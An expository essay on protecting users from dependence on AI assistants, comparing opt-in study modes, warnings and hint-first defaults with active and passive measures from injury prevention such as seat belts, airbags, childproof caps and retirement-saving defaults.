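# Passive and active protection against dependence on AI assistants

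## Dependence on AI assistants and two kinds of protection

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks given in ordinary language. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI in some form. Someone who relies on an assistant may accept a wrong answer from it, and over time may lose a skill or never build it. The two broad kinds of protection against this take their names from injury prevention. Active protection, like a manual seat belt, works only if the person acts each time. Passive protection, like an airbag, works without the person having to choose or remember it.

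A student working through a fractions worksheet reaches 5/6 − 1/3. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of the easiest problems in its experiments, where people could get the solution by typing "answer?" to an assistant in a sidebar. The assistant might reply "1/2", and the student copies it and moves on. It might instead give the student a hint to rewrite 1/3 in sixths and then subtract. Or it might give 1/2 with a warning that AI makes mistakes.

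The warning is almost useless on this problem, because a current assistant will get the answer right. The risk is that the student won't learn to subtract fractions, and only the hint addresses that. If a nurse asked about an unusual drug dose, the warning would matter much more and the hint would be irritating.

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing part of a mental task to an external aid. Most of it is harmless, like writing a shopping list. A student who types "answer?" to an AI assistant is doing a narrower kind called answer offloading, which means asking for the complete answer to a task they could have practised.

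### Three harms that people run together

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement would have been better. It happens at a particular moment and leaves an error in a particular piece of work. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses doctors, financial professionals and other skilled people who use AI to support decisions. It pairs over-reliance with under-reliance, where people trust their own judgement when the system would have served them better. Considering both helps in judging proposed remedies, because a measure that makes people doubt everything an assistant produces will reduce over-reliance but may not improve their decisions.

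Deskilling is the loss of a skill one had. An auditor who could once plan an audit alone, but no longer can after some years of working with support software, has lost a skill even if every audit in those years was sound. Failing to acquire a skill is a separate harm that mostly affects students and trainees, such as the student with the worksheet, who has not yet learned to subtract fractions.

Writers do not always distinguish these. Buijsman and colleagues discuss the hindering of new skills under the heading of deskilling, though they concede that one of their examples, students who gave weaker peer feedback without an AI tool, may not strictly be deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who argue that work on AI safety has neglected deskilling, use "over-reliance" to mean excessive dependence in general and treat deskilling as one of its results.

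Distinguishing these harms matters in practice because each needs its own test. To detect over-reliance, a researcher can insert a wrong answer while the person is using the assistant and see whether they accept it. A researcher can detect deskilling only by testing the person without the assistant and comparing the result with how well they did before. If the person never acquired the skill, there is no earlier performance to use, so the researcher has to compare them with similar learners who had no assistant or a different one.

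The harms can also make each other worse. A beginner who subtracts the numerators and denominators separately will calculate 5/6 − 1/3 as 4/3. Someone who knows fractions can see that this is wrong because 4/3 is larger than 5/6, but someone who has never learned them would accept it from an assistant as readily as the correct answer, 1/2.

### Why dependence is not itself a harm

Epistemic dependence means relying on another person or a system, such as an AI assistant, for what one believes or for the reasoning behind it. The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic reasons against minimizing such dependence long before AI assistants existed. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a virtually endless list of things that he, a finite person, believed without having the evidence himself, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor.

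In Hardwig's analysis, person A has evidence for a proposition p. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons concern A, and in particular whether A has carried out the inquiry that the question calls for. Hardwig held that this is enough to make B's belief rational, even if B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and perhaps would not understand it. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

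Hardwig then made the stronger claim that rationality sometimes requires refusing to think for oneself. A person who pursued independence on every subject would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Experts have to rely on others too. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

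Buijsman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about skills. They argue that a programmer who gives up some ability to write code alone may have no reason to complain if programmer and assistant together now produce better code than the programmer once did. They worry much more about people losing independent judgement in decisions or control over their own values.

So we can conclude very little from the mere fact that someone depends on an assistant. But some of the conditions in Hardwig's argument are harder to meet with an assistant than with a cardiologist. The layperson needs good reasons to trust the expert. A patient can ask other physicians about the cardiologist, which Hardwig treats as a longer chain of the same kind. He also allows a layperson to refuse to defer when the expert has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. Buijsman and colleagues point out that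 users of AI systems often have only general claims about reliability to go on, because the systems seldom signal that a particular output is wrong. Radiologists learn the signs that a scan is failing, but users have no comparable list of signs for a chatbot's paragraph on tax law. A user may therefore depend on an assistant rationally for help with fractions and over-rely on it a few questions later in the same conversation, with nothing on the screen to mark the change.

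Hardwig was also writing about what to believe rather than what to learn. A patient can defer to a cardiologist without trying to become one, but a student working on fractions is trying to learn how to subtract them. Even if the student rationally believes that the answer is 1/2 because a reliable source said so, that belief does not help the student learn to subtract fractions.

Hardwig accepted that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that thinking for oneself remains the right ideal for experts, even if it is a poor one for everyone else. On that view, a trainee radiologist has reasons to work unaided that her patients do not have, though they may all consult the same AI assistant.

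### From advice to restriction

If dependence as such is not the target, protection has to be more selective than keeping people away from assistants, and the vocabulary of injury prevention can help. William Haddon, a physician who led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, recalled in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that he began using the words "active" and "passive" in the early 1960s. He called measures active if they require much action from individuals and passive if they require none, and he proposed placing every public health measure on a scale between the two. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) illustrates the two ends with drinking water. A city can purify the public supply, which is passive protection, or require people to boil their own water, which is active.

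Most measures fall between passive and active. Vaccination takes one visit, while boiling water must be done every day, and Haddon emphasized whether a measure needs the public's *continued* cooperation. Teret and Teret (1995), in *Injury and Injury Control*, describe efforts to stop hot tap water from scalding children, which moved step by step from active to passive protection. Parents could keep young children away from the taps. They could turn the water heater down to 125°F, which they would need to do only once, but someone would have to persuade them to do it. Or the manufacturer could set the heater to a safe level at the factory, which would make the tap safer even if the parents had never thought about scalds.

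Haddon did not apply his terms to reasoning, so extending them to it is an inference, but the steps for an assistant fit them fairly well.

Advice is at the active end of the range. A teacher might tell the class to attempt each problem before asking an assistant for help, or a government might run one of the information campaigns that Chalkidis and Søgaard recommend. The student then has to remember the advice when a one-word request to the assistant would get the answer.

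A setting that the user must switch on is further along this range. Examples include the study modes in several commercial assistants and standing instructions that users write themselves. Veletsianos (2025), in *ChatGPTs 'Helpful' Suggestions Are Actually a Design Problem*, drafts an instruction telling the chatbot to do only what the user has requested and to stop offering to do more. He then objects to his own suggestion, arguing that it puts the burden on users when the temptation comes from how companies have designed the system.

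A protective setting can also be on by default, which means it applies unless the user switches it off or makes a special request. Veletsianos proposes that an assistant could give hints, questions or partial frameworks by default and leave the rest for the user to complete. A student who wants the plain answer can still get it, but only by taking a deliberate step. Veletsianos doubts that companies will adopt such designs voluntarily, since smoother and more extensive help probably keeps people using, and paying for, the product.

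The most passive protection is a restriction that the user cannot remove. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the company's first published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a developer who builds an algebra tutor for 9th-grade students and instructs the model to give hints but not the full solution. If a student demands the answer, the developer's instruction takes precedence. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A restriction of this kind, which makes an assistant give hints or explanations instead of full solutions, is a guardrail.

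However, a student who cannot remove the guardrail inside that tutor can still open another assistant in the next tab, whereas people seldom have a second water supply.

### Automatic start and effortless operation

The steps from advice to restriction rank measures by what users must do to have the protection in place, but leave out what users must do after that. Haddon's definition doesn't distinguish between the two. This causes no problem with purified water, because the people who drink it don't have to do anything to start the protection or to benefit from it.

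Even among his own subjects, the two do not always go together. Baker and Haddon describe the buzzers and starter locks of 1970s cars, which worked automatically but did not protect anyone who left the belt unfastened. Another example is the smoke alarm, which safety workers once regarded as a panacea, according to *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control* (2010), and now teach people to maintain by testing the batteries. A law can compel motorcyclists to wear helmets, but the rider still has to put one on before every trip. *Role of EMS in Injury Prevention*, a set of university course slides for paramedic training, lists a grid called the "Pat Barry Four Square" with the terms mandatory, voluntary, active and passive.

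The hint-first assistant is the most important case here. It starts automatically, so a student who types "answer?" gets a hint even if they have never heard of a study mode. But the hint achieves nothing until the student works out that 1/3 is two sixths. The assistant therefore fails Baker and Haddon's test for passive protection, which requires the protection to be effective without individual cooperation. When the aim is to build a skill, no better design will remove the effort, because that effort is how the student practices the skill.

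Fully passive protection is easier to imagine against wrong answers than against dependence. An assistant that checks its arithmetic before replying spares all its users some errors, even if they don't know about the check, but this doesn't make a student any better at fractions.

The table sorts some common measures by who starts them and whether they make the user think. It includes forced pauses, a form of cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing is any interface step that makes people think before they see or accept an AI system's output.

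| | Mental effort is optional | Mental effort is required |
|---|---|---|
| **The user starts it** | AI literacy lessons | Opt-in study modes |
| **The system starts it** | Warnings; pauses that only make the user wait | Hint-first defaults; pauses that require the user's own answer first |

Some of these placements are debatable. A school can make AI literacy lessons compulsory, but students have to apply them on their own. Warnings appear without the user asking for them and can be pointed. Veletsianos imagines a chatbot that, after a run of requests, remarks on how much of the work the user has handed over. He also expects that users may come to click through milder prompts without reading them, and nothing about a warning prevents that. Forced pauses appear twice because a person can sit through a ten-second delay without thinking about the task, whereas a box that stays locked until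 they type their own answer requires them to do something. Even "required" is a matter of degree, since a determined student can type nonsense into the box or keep asking a tutor for hints until only the last step remains.

Still, the grid makes some comparisons cleaner. If an opt-in study mode and a hint-first default give the same hints, they differ only in whether the student or the system starts them. A warning and a hint-first default both start automatically, but they differ in whether the student can carry on without thinking. A trial comparing an opt-in study mode with a plain warning would change both factors at once, so it would be impossible to tell which one caused any difference in results.

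The question is which measures protect reasoning across all the people who use an assistant, including those who would never ask for protection. If only one student in twenty switches on an excellent study mode, it doesn't help the other nineteen. A hint-first default reaches all twenty at first, though some will turn it off or go elsewhere. It will also reach people who don't need it, such as a carpenter who learned fractions thirty years ago and only wants to know where to cut a shelf.

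## Injury prevention: automatic protection compared with changing behaviour

For more than fifty years, injury researchers have studied highly effective measures that few people use, recording who fastens a seat belt, who closes the medicine bottle and who still dies. Much of their evidence favours automatic protection, but the seat belt, their most studied example, is an active measure that eventually saved more lives than the airbag.

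### Injury as a transfer of energy

Haddon's preference for passive measures grew out of a physical account of injury. Baker and Haddon argued that energy is the agent of most injuries, just as a virus is the agent of polio. Mechanical energy causes the damage in crashes, falls and shootings, heat in burns, and electrical energy in electrocutions. The harm occurs when too much energy reaches the body, or when it arrives too fast. Poisoning and drowning do not fit this account exactly, but Baker and Haddon thought that much the same principles applied to preventing them.

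The idea started with Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot in the First World War who survived a serious crash and wondered why other men had died in much milder ones. In 1942 he published an analysis of workmen and others who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Haddon recounts this in a chapter from the American Association for Automotive Medicine (2021). Baker and Haddon add the case of John Stapp, who, while strapped in, slowed from 632 mph to zero in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average deceleration of about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. If a well-restrained body can survive that, many deaths in ordinary crashes result from how the energy reached the body.

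This gave safety workers many more places to intervene. Baker and Haddon divided every injury into three phases. Before a crash, a city can separate pedestrians from traffic. During the crash, a guardrail, a padded dashboard or a belt can limit the energy that reaches the occupants. Afterwards, a fast ambulance can keep an injured person alive. Traditional "accident prevention" dealt almost entirely with the first phase, mostly by urging people to be more careful.

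Baker and Haddon also disliked the phrase "human error". When a driver fails to see a car coming from the right at an intersection, people usually blame the driver, even if a building blocked the view. They argued that even when the driver is at fault, the main cause of a crash need not determine the remedy. A guardrail or an airbag can save a drunk driver, a beginner, or someone whose brakes have failed.

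In 1974 Haddon published a short article that contrasted passive approaches with active ones, and the same year he and Baker argued that passive protection was preferable wherever it was feasible. Kelley put it more strongly in *Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death* (1975), which credited passive approaches with "great and lasting effectiveness" throughout the history of public health and accused carmakers of choosing active ones too often.

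### Persuasion, law and automatic protection

The 1985 US report *Injury in America* turned this preference into a ranking. Its chapter on prevention, the National Academies' *Prevention of Injury*, lists three general strategies: persuading people to protect themselves, for example by installing smoke detectors; requiring the behaviour by law; and building the protection in, as with automatic sprinklers. It states as a basic research finding that legal requirements generally work better than persuasion and that automatic protection works best.

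Its main reason is that the people at highest risk tend to be the hardest to influence. Teenagers were much less likely than adults to wear seat belts, whether or not a law required it. People who drove after losing their licenses were in more fatal crashes than average. Campaigns and laws therefore tend to first reach careful people, who need them least.

Another reason is that fewer people adopt a recommended behaviour when it takes more work or must be done more often. The National Academies illustrate this with child poisoning. A manufacturer can sell a medicine in bottles that hold too little to poison a child, so parents don't have to do anything. A childproof cap works well, but parents sometimes leave it off. Telling parents to lock the cabinet after each use is the least effective of the three measures.

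Baker and Haddon describe the best early test of persuasion, a controlled trial of television messages run by Leon Robertson and colleagues. The researchers used a community with two separate cable systems, built for marketing studies. Households on one cable repeatedly saw a variety of professionally made messages encouraging seat belt use, and households on the other did not. Belt use did not rise among the viewers. A national version of the campaign would have cost about seven million dollars.

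Other campaigns did little better. *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (Fleischer, 1972) drew on 22,000 vehicle observations and 2,000 telephone interviews and found that public service announcements had little effect on belt use or attitudes to belts. Waller, Li and colleagues (1984), in *Evaluation of the effect of perception of risk messages*, tested brief messages about the risk of injury, followed up by telephone, and could not show an increase in belt use. Lichtenstein, a decision researcher, noted that most people already knew that belts worked, but only a small percentage wore them.

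Persuasion sometimes works, especially when it is personal or frequent. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use Among Young Adults*, randomized 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41% said they always wore one, compared with 20% of the control group. These results were self-reported and covered only six weeks. The Institute of Medicine's *Prevention Research* (1999) cites a randomized trial in which nurses visited low-income mothers at home for two years after a birth and significantly reduced injuries to their children, though such visits cost far more per family than a television message.

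Researchers can't randomly assign medicine packaging across a whole country, so the evidence for automatic protection comes mainly from comparisons over time. A 1970 US law required childproof containers for hazardous household substances and limited a bottle of baby aspirin to 30 pills. Poisoning killed 226 American children under five in 1970 and 55 in 1985, according to the Institute of Medicine. Some of that fall might have happened without the law. A 1996 study by Gregory Rodgers provides stronger evidence because it adjusted for long-term safety trends and for changes in how many prescription drugs people took. It linked child-resistant packaging of those drugs to a 45% lower death rate, or about 460 fewer child deaths between 1974 and 1992.

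Childproof caps are only partly passive, since somebody has to close the bottle. Window guards, which New York City promoted in the 1970s to stop children falling from apartments, take less effort because a landlord or parent fits them once. A family doesn't have to do anything when a water heater's temperature is set at the factory, and the Institute of Medicine lists laws requiring a safe preset temperature among its examples of effective measures against burns.

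The clearest example of automatic protection was unintended. British gas suppliers lowered the carbon monoxide content of cooking gas for reasons unrelated to suicide prevention. The overall suicide rate fell as they did so, and 1970s studies cited by the Institute of Medicine found that people did not turn to other means. Nobody had to volunteer for this protection, so there was no self-selection by more careful people. The case also answers a common objection to restrictions by showing that people who cannot do a harmful thing one way do not always do it another way.

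### Efficacy multiplied by coverage

These examples involve different hazards, so we cannot use them to measure how much better automatic protection is than active protection. In cars, the two can be compared directly because seat belts and airbags protect the same people in the same crashes.

Suppose that 1,000 drivers would die in a year if nobody wore a belt. Let E be the efficacy of belts, meaning the fraction of those deaths that belts would prevent if everyone wore one, and let u be the share of drivers who do. If belted and unbelted drivers get into equally dangerous crashes, the belted ones would have accounted for 1,000 × u of the deaths. Belts prevent a fraction E of these. So the share of all deaths prevented is

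benefit = E × u,

or efficacy times coverage. An airbag follows the same rule, but its coverage is close to 100% once every car has one, so its benefit is simply its efficacy.

*Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1999), a report to Congress by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that lap-and-shoulder belts reduce a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%, while airbags reduce an unbelted driver's risk by about 14%. The airbag figure is low because frontal airbags help mainly in frontal crashes, which caused 64% of front-seat deaths according to NHTSA's *The Safety Problem*.

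Airbags alone therefore save more lives than belts alone when 0.45 × u is less than 0.14, or when belt use is below about 31%. In 1983 only 14% of American drivers wore belts, so belts prevented about 6% of deaths, less than half of what airbags in every car would have prevented. At that level of use, Haddon was right to prefer the airbag, even though a belt is about three times as effective for the person wearing it.

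The break-even point depends on the airbag estimate and the type of vehicle. In a review of belt laws, Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues put the effect of airbags alone at 10%, which would lower the break-even point to 22%. Belts work better in light trucks than in cars, cutting front-seat deaths by 60% according to the National Safety Council. If airbags are as effective in light trucks as in cars, the break-even point for trucks is about 23%.

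### When people who skip belts also crash more

Unbelted drivers crash more often than belted ones, but the simple rule assumes that both are equally likely to crash. Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, worked out the consequences in *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter on his website, Science Serving Society. Some of his data came from photographs of approaching cars on Michigan roads. The photographs showed whether the driver wore a belt, and the license plate was used to find the driver's record of crashes and violations. In seven estimates, from these photographs and from data on fatal crashes, the crash rate of unbelted drivers was 28% to 86% higher than that of belted drivers, with an average of 53%.

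Evans called the result "selective recruitment". He imagined all drivers in a line, from the most willing to wear a belt to the least willing, with crash rates rising along the line. As belt use grows it moves down the line, so the first people to buckle up are the safest drivers and the last are the most dangerous. For a population that starts with no belt use, his formula for the share of deaths prevented is

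benefit = E × (u + k × u³) / (1 + k),

where k measures how steeply danger rises with reluctance. If k is zero, everyone is equally dangerous and the formula reduces to E × u. A 53% difference in crash rates, measured when 14% of drivers wore belts, gives k ≈ 0.47. In this model the most reluctant driver crashes about 2.4 times as often as the most willing one.

E is multiplied by the share of the danger that belts cover, which is well below the share of people who wear them when few people do. When 14% of drivers wore belts, those drivers would have accounted for less than 10% of deaths if nobody had worn one. The table calculates both versions of the rule with a belt efficacy of 45%. Airbags alone would prevent about 14% of deaths in every row.

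| Belt use | Deaths prevented by belts if everyone crashes equally often | Deaths prevented by belts if unbelted drivers crash more |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (1983) | 6% | 4% |
| 31% | 14% | 10% |
| 42% | 19% | 14% |
| 69% (1997) | 31% | 26% |
| 91.3% (2025) | 41% | 39% |

The break-even point moves from 31% to about 42%. This arithmetic underlies the ranking in *Injury in America*. When the people a measure misses are also the most likely to be harmed, counting how many people use it overstates the benefit of an active measure. This also explains why early belt laws reduced deaths less than expected. Using Evans's figure of 41% for belt efficacy, a law that raised use from 20% to 40% should have reduced deaths among the people it covered by about 9% if everyone crashed equally often. Evans calculated a reduction of 6.7% with selective recruitment.

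Evans measured his 53% when most people didn't wear seat belts, and the gap may be larger now that few people go without them. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), 91.2% of front-seat occupants wore belts in 2024, but 39.7% of those who died in daytime crashes were unbelted. If both groups were equally likely to be in potentially fatal crashes and belts cut deaths by 45%, the unbelted would make up only about 15% of the dead. To reach 39.7%, they would have to be in such crashes almost four times as often. This estimate is rough because belts work better in trucks and roadside observers see only a sample of traffic, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

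### Seat-belt laws made an active measure succeed

In the table, belts overtake airbags long before everyone wears them. The same happened in practice, contrary to a strict reading of "passive beats active". Belt use in the United States rose from 14% in 1983 to 69% in 1997, and has been above 90% in recent years.

Laws raised seat belt use to levels that persuasion alone had not achieved. The Australian state of Victoria required drivers and front passengers to wear belts from December 1970, and within a year about 75% of drivers in cars with belts were wearing them. When Britain's law took effect in January 1983, use jumped from about 40% to 90%. The statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin later estimated that deaths fell by 18% among drivers and 25% among front-seat passengers.

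Switzerland is an unusually clean natural experiment because it introduced a seat-belt law in 1976, dropped it in 1977 after a petition by voters, and passed a new one in 1980. Evans's 1991 chapter reports clear effects at every change. In the United States, 26 states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws after Congress stopped penalizing states without them. Deaths in those states rose by about 25% compared with states that kept their laws. Other analysts estimated increases of 7% to 40%, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

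These laws worked partly because police can see belts and helmets from the road. The National Academies report that about half of motorcyclists wore helmets without a law and almost all did with one. Enforcement also matters. One analysis that Evans cites found that deaths fell by 9.9% in US states where police can stop a car just because someone is unbelted, and by 6.8% in states where they need another reason, such as speeding. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Occupant Injury*, a review of US public health measures, recommends belt laws and stronger enforcement but finds insufficient evidence that education about child seats works on its own.

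Evans (2004) drew a broader conclusion from such results in *Measures to improve traffic safety*, arguing that how people drive matters far more than how engineers build cars. Large American and British studies from the 1970s found that road users contributed to more than 90% of crashes. Evans conceded that safer cars might still be the best remedy, just as better packaging may be the best way to protect parcels from careless handling. But he thought carmakers had already made most of the feasible safety improvements, and that changes in behaviour now had more to offer. He cited the fall in smoking among American adults from 44% to 23% between 1950 and 2000, as social norms changed.

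Robertson, who had run the television trial, disagreed sharply. In Robertson and Evans (2005), an exchange about Evans's book, he objected that Evans compared countries without properly allowing for the growth in vehicles, population density or the mix of vehicles on the road. This is a fair criticism of the national comparisons, but it does not weaken the evidence from the belt laws, because the Swiss and American reversals do not depend on comparing one country's driving culture with another's. The laws support a narrower claim than Evans's general one: a government can get nearly everyone to perform a simple, visible action if it is willing to require the action and enforce the requirement.

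### The interlock and the first airbags

Automatic measures can also fail, as the ignition interlock did because people would not put up with it. American carmakers had first tried reminding drivers with buzzers and lights. Baker and Haddon report that these had no substantial effect on belt use in 1972 models and that most people found ways around them. From the 1974 model year, many cars had an interlock that kept them from starting until the people in front had followed a sequence that included handling their belts. In early counts, about half of the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the interlock.

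Raising belt use from 25% to 50% would have cut deaths among those drivers by roughly 10% to 13%, if belts worked as well then as NHTSA later estimated. The exact figure depends on how much riskier the unbelted drivers were. But the lock slightly annoyed every driver at every start, including people who only wanted to move the car a few feet. The public hated it, and before the end of 1974 Congress barred the regulator from requiring it, so future buyers lost its benefit.

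An airbag is nearly invisible until a crash, so it did not annoy people in this way, but it did harm some of them. By September 1998, NHTSA had confirmed that passenger airbags had killed 66 infants and children. Fifteen were infants in rear-facing seats, which put the child's head close to the bag. Most of the others were unbelted or improperly restrained, and often slid forward when the driver braked before the crash. For passengers under 13, the available data showed a higher risk of death in frontal crashes with a passenger airbag than without one.

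Airbags were still saving many more people than they killed. NHTSA estimated that they saved 2,263 lives from 1987 through 1997. But that total was no comfort to a parent whose child was at risk, and the child had no say. People can choose not to use active protection when it does not suit them, whereas a passive device acts on everyone in its way, including people unlike those it was designed for.

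In response, NHTSA changed its rules in 1997 so that manufacturers could quickly install redesigned airbags, which were 20% to 35% less powerful. The response also relied on active measures: warning labels, switches to turn the bag off, and advice to put children in the back seat. So airbags, the standard example of passive protection, came to depend on parents reading a label and acting on it to keep children safe.

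### Whether people offset protection by taking more risk

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a deeper objection in 1975, arguing that drivers in safer cars take more risks, so that the American vehicle standards of the 1960s had saved few lives overall and had shifted some deaths from occupants to pedestrians. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation. If it cancelled the whole benefit of protection, the rule of efficacy times coverage would be useless, because the efficacy figure is valid only if behaviour stays the same. In another chapter on Science Serving Society, Evans makes the same assumption when he defines effectiveness as the reduction in harm when people start using a device and change nothing else.

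The National Academies replied in 1985 that the evidence for the standards was overwhelming and that observational studies of behaviour had found no increase in risk-taking. They considered the case for compensation mainly theoretical.

British data gave the critics more concrete evidence. Harvey and Durbin found that after the belt law, deaths rose by 27% among rear-seat passengers, 13% among cyclists and 8% among pedestrians, none of whom the law covered. The rise among rear-seat passengers was clearly significant, and the other two were borderline. We would expect this pattern if belted drivers had become more reckless. However, Harvey and Durbin were reluctant to accept that explanation, partly because serious injuries showed no significant increase in any of the three groups. Serious injuries are more numerous than deaths, so their trends are more reliable. Some passengers had also probably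 moved to the back seat to avoid wearing belts.

American studies that combined data from all the states with belt laws found no change in risk for other road users. Deaths among the people covered fell by 6% to 9%, less than the 9.7% predicted by Evans's formula. He attributed most of the shortfall to lower belt use at night, when many fatal crashes happen and observers are not counting belt use. His explanation is plausible, but he chose the size of the adjustment after seeing the results. Risk compensation could therefore still account for some of the shortfall, though not enough to cancel the benefit.

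W. Kip Viscusi, another economist, similarly argued in 1984 that childproof caps on medicine bottles had a "lulling effect". Parents trusted the caps and grew less careful about where they kept medicines, and sometimes left the bottles open because the caps were a nuisance. He found no clear benefit for aspirin and an increase in poisonings from painkillers without safety caps. Rodgers's later finding of a 45% lower death rate is the best evidence against Viscusi's argument, but it does not quite refute it. Rodgers studied deaths from prescription drugs, while Viscusi studied poisonings from over-the-counter painkillers, and most such poisonings are not fatal. Both could be right if the caps prevented many deaths but also made some parents careless with other medicine bottles.

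The evidence is against complete risk compensation but does not rule out partial compensation. The amount probably depends on whether people notice the protection. A parent who struggles with a childproof cap every day may well become less careful because of it. Few people know that the guardrails on their route are stronger, let alone drive faster because of them.

### When passive protection wins

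Passive protection does more good than active protection when its efficacy multiplied by the share of the danger it covers is higher. An airbag has about a third of a belt's efficacy, so it needed roughly three times the coverage to do as much good. A passive measure as effective as the active one would do more good unless everyone used the active one. The comparison therefore depends partly on how much efficacy designers give up to make the protection automatic. NHTSA found that even automatic belts, which wrapped around the occupant without any action, cut serious injuries by 49% when people used them, compared with 64% for manual belts.

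The case for passive protection is strongest where use of the active measure is low and likely to stay low. This is true of daily tasks done in private, such as locking a medicine cabinet, because a law has little effect on them. Seat belts were an unusually good candidate for an active measure because they are visible from the roadside and take two seconds to fasten. The case for passive protection is stronger still when the people who skip the active measure are the ones in most danger.

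But a passive measure helps only while it stays in place. The interlock lasted little more than a year because it got in the way of people who saw no need for it. A lower water heater temperature is easier to accept because people can still take hot showers. A passive measure also has to suit nearly everyone it affects, which the first passenger airbags did not. And it must not make people so confident that they stop taking precautions they still need.

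Automatic protection and behaviour change can often be combined. A driver with both a belt and an airbag has about a 50% lower risk of death than a driver with neither. On NHTSA's figures and the simple version of the rule, at the 1983 level of belt use, airbags in every car would have prevented about 13% of deaths in addition to those prevented by belts. At today's level of belt use, they add about 6%, mostly by giving belted drivers some extra protection.

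The two kinds of protection also helped each other politically. In 1984 the US government ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, under a rule that offered a choice between this passive protection and state belt laws. No state had a belt law in 1983, but 49 did by 1999. NHTSA credited the 1984 rule with prompting these laws, which became the most successful active measure in American road safety.

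## Does the lesson carry over from injury to reasoning?

The case for a protective default in an AI assistant, such as giving hints before answers, follows the same pattern as the case for a water heater with a safe factory setting. The argument has six premises:

1. Advice about using an assistant well takes self-control at every request, so many people will not follow it.
2. People seldom notice the harm while the assistant is working, so they do not correct themselves.
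3. Most people keep whatever default a product comes with.
4. A protective default protects the people who keep it.
5. Nearly everyone it affects is better off with it.
6. People cannot easily get around it.

If all of these are true, a protective default does more good than advice across all the people who use an assistant.

All six claims hold for the water heater. For an AI assistant, the claims about advice, unnoticed harm and defaults hold reasonably well. The first doubtful claim is that keeping a default is enough to protect a skill.

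### Temptation and unnoticed harm

Fastening a seat belt takes two seconds, but trying a maths problem before asking for help can take ten minutes, and the student has to decide to do it again on the next problem. A student who is stuck has more reason to type "answer?" than one who can already subtract fractions, and would also learn more from a few minutes' work. Evans found that drivers who didn't wear seat belts crashed more often than those who did. Within a single evening of homework, a student may similarly skip the attempt on the problems where it would help most, though this is a guess by analogy.

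Buijsman and colleagues explain why people notice so little. Someone digging with a good shovel thinks about the hole, and thinks about the shovel only when it bends. AI systems rarely give such a signal, so people keep using them without checking. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, add that people mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. Lost skill is even harder to notice than a wrong answer. Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, write that deskilling is not "abrupt or immediately visible", because everyday convenience gets people used to it.

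A driver learns nothing about the value of a seat belt from a thousand safe trips, but a student who has copied every answer may discover at the next exam how little they learned. Most working adults never take such an exam, so the comparison with drivers fits them better.

### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with a total of 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, where an option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in version, where they had to ask for it. On yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the datasets, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations.

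Psychologists have three main explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. Most people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to make the default look like a recommendation, make it look like the status quo, or make opting out take effort. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because effort hardly varied across the studies. It varies a lot in real policies. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box,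 and later required a notarized statement.

These explanations don't all favour a hint-first assistant. A student may well take the setting as a recommendation if it comes from a teacher. But Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, and many users may distrust an AI company. Loss aversion could even work against hints, because someone who has had full answers for three years will probably see those as the status quo and a hint as a loss.

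The effect of a default also depends on what people already wanted. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes a study of organ donation in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. So the opt-out default mostly matched what people would have chosen anyway. If most students would choose the answer when asked neutrally, a hint-first default is much less likely to work.

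Retirement saving is a closer comparison than organ donation, because the saver feels the cost every month. Automatic enrollment became famous after a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50% when it was not. Later work has been less encouraging:

- Beshears, Guo and colleagues, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied a plan that took an unusually large share of pay. After a year, only 25% of employees had not opted out of that rate.
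- Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, counted what happens when people change jobs and withdraw their savings. Fortune (2024) reported from an earlier version of the paper that automatic enrollment raised net contributions by only 0.6% of income per year. Where plans also raised the savings rate by default, just 40% of workers accepted the first increase.
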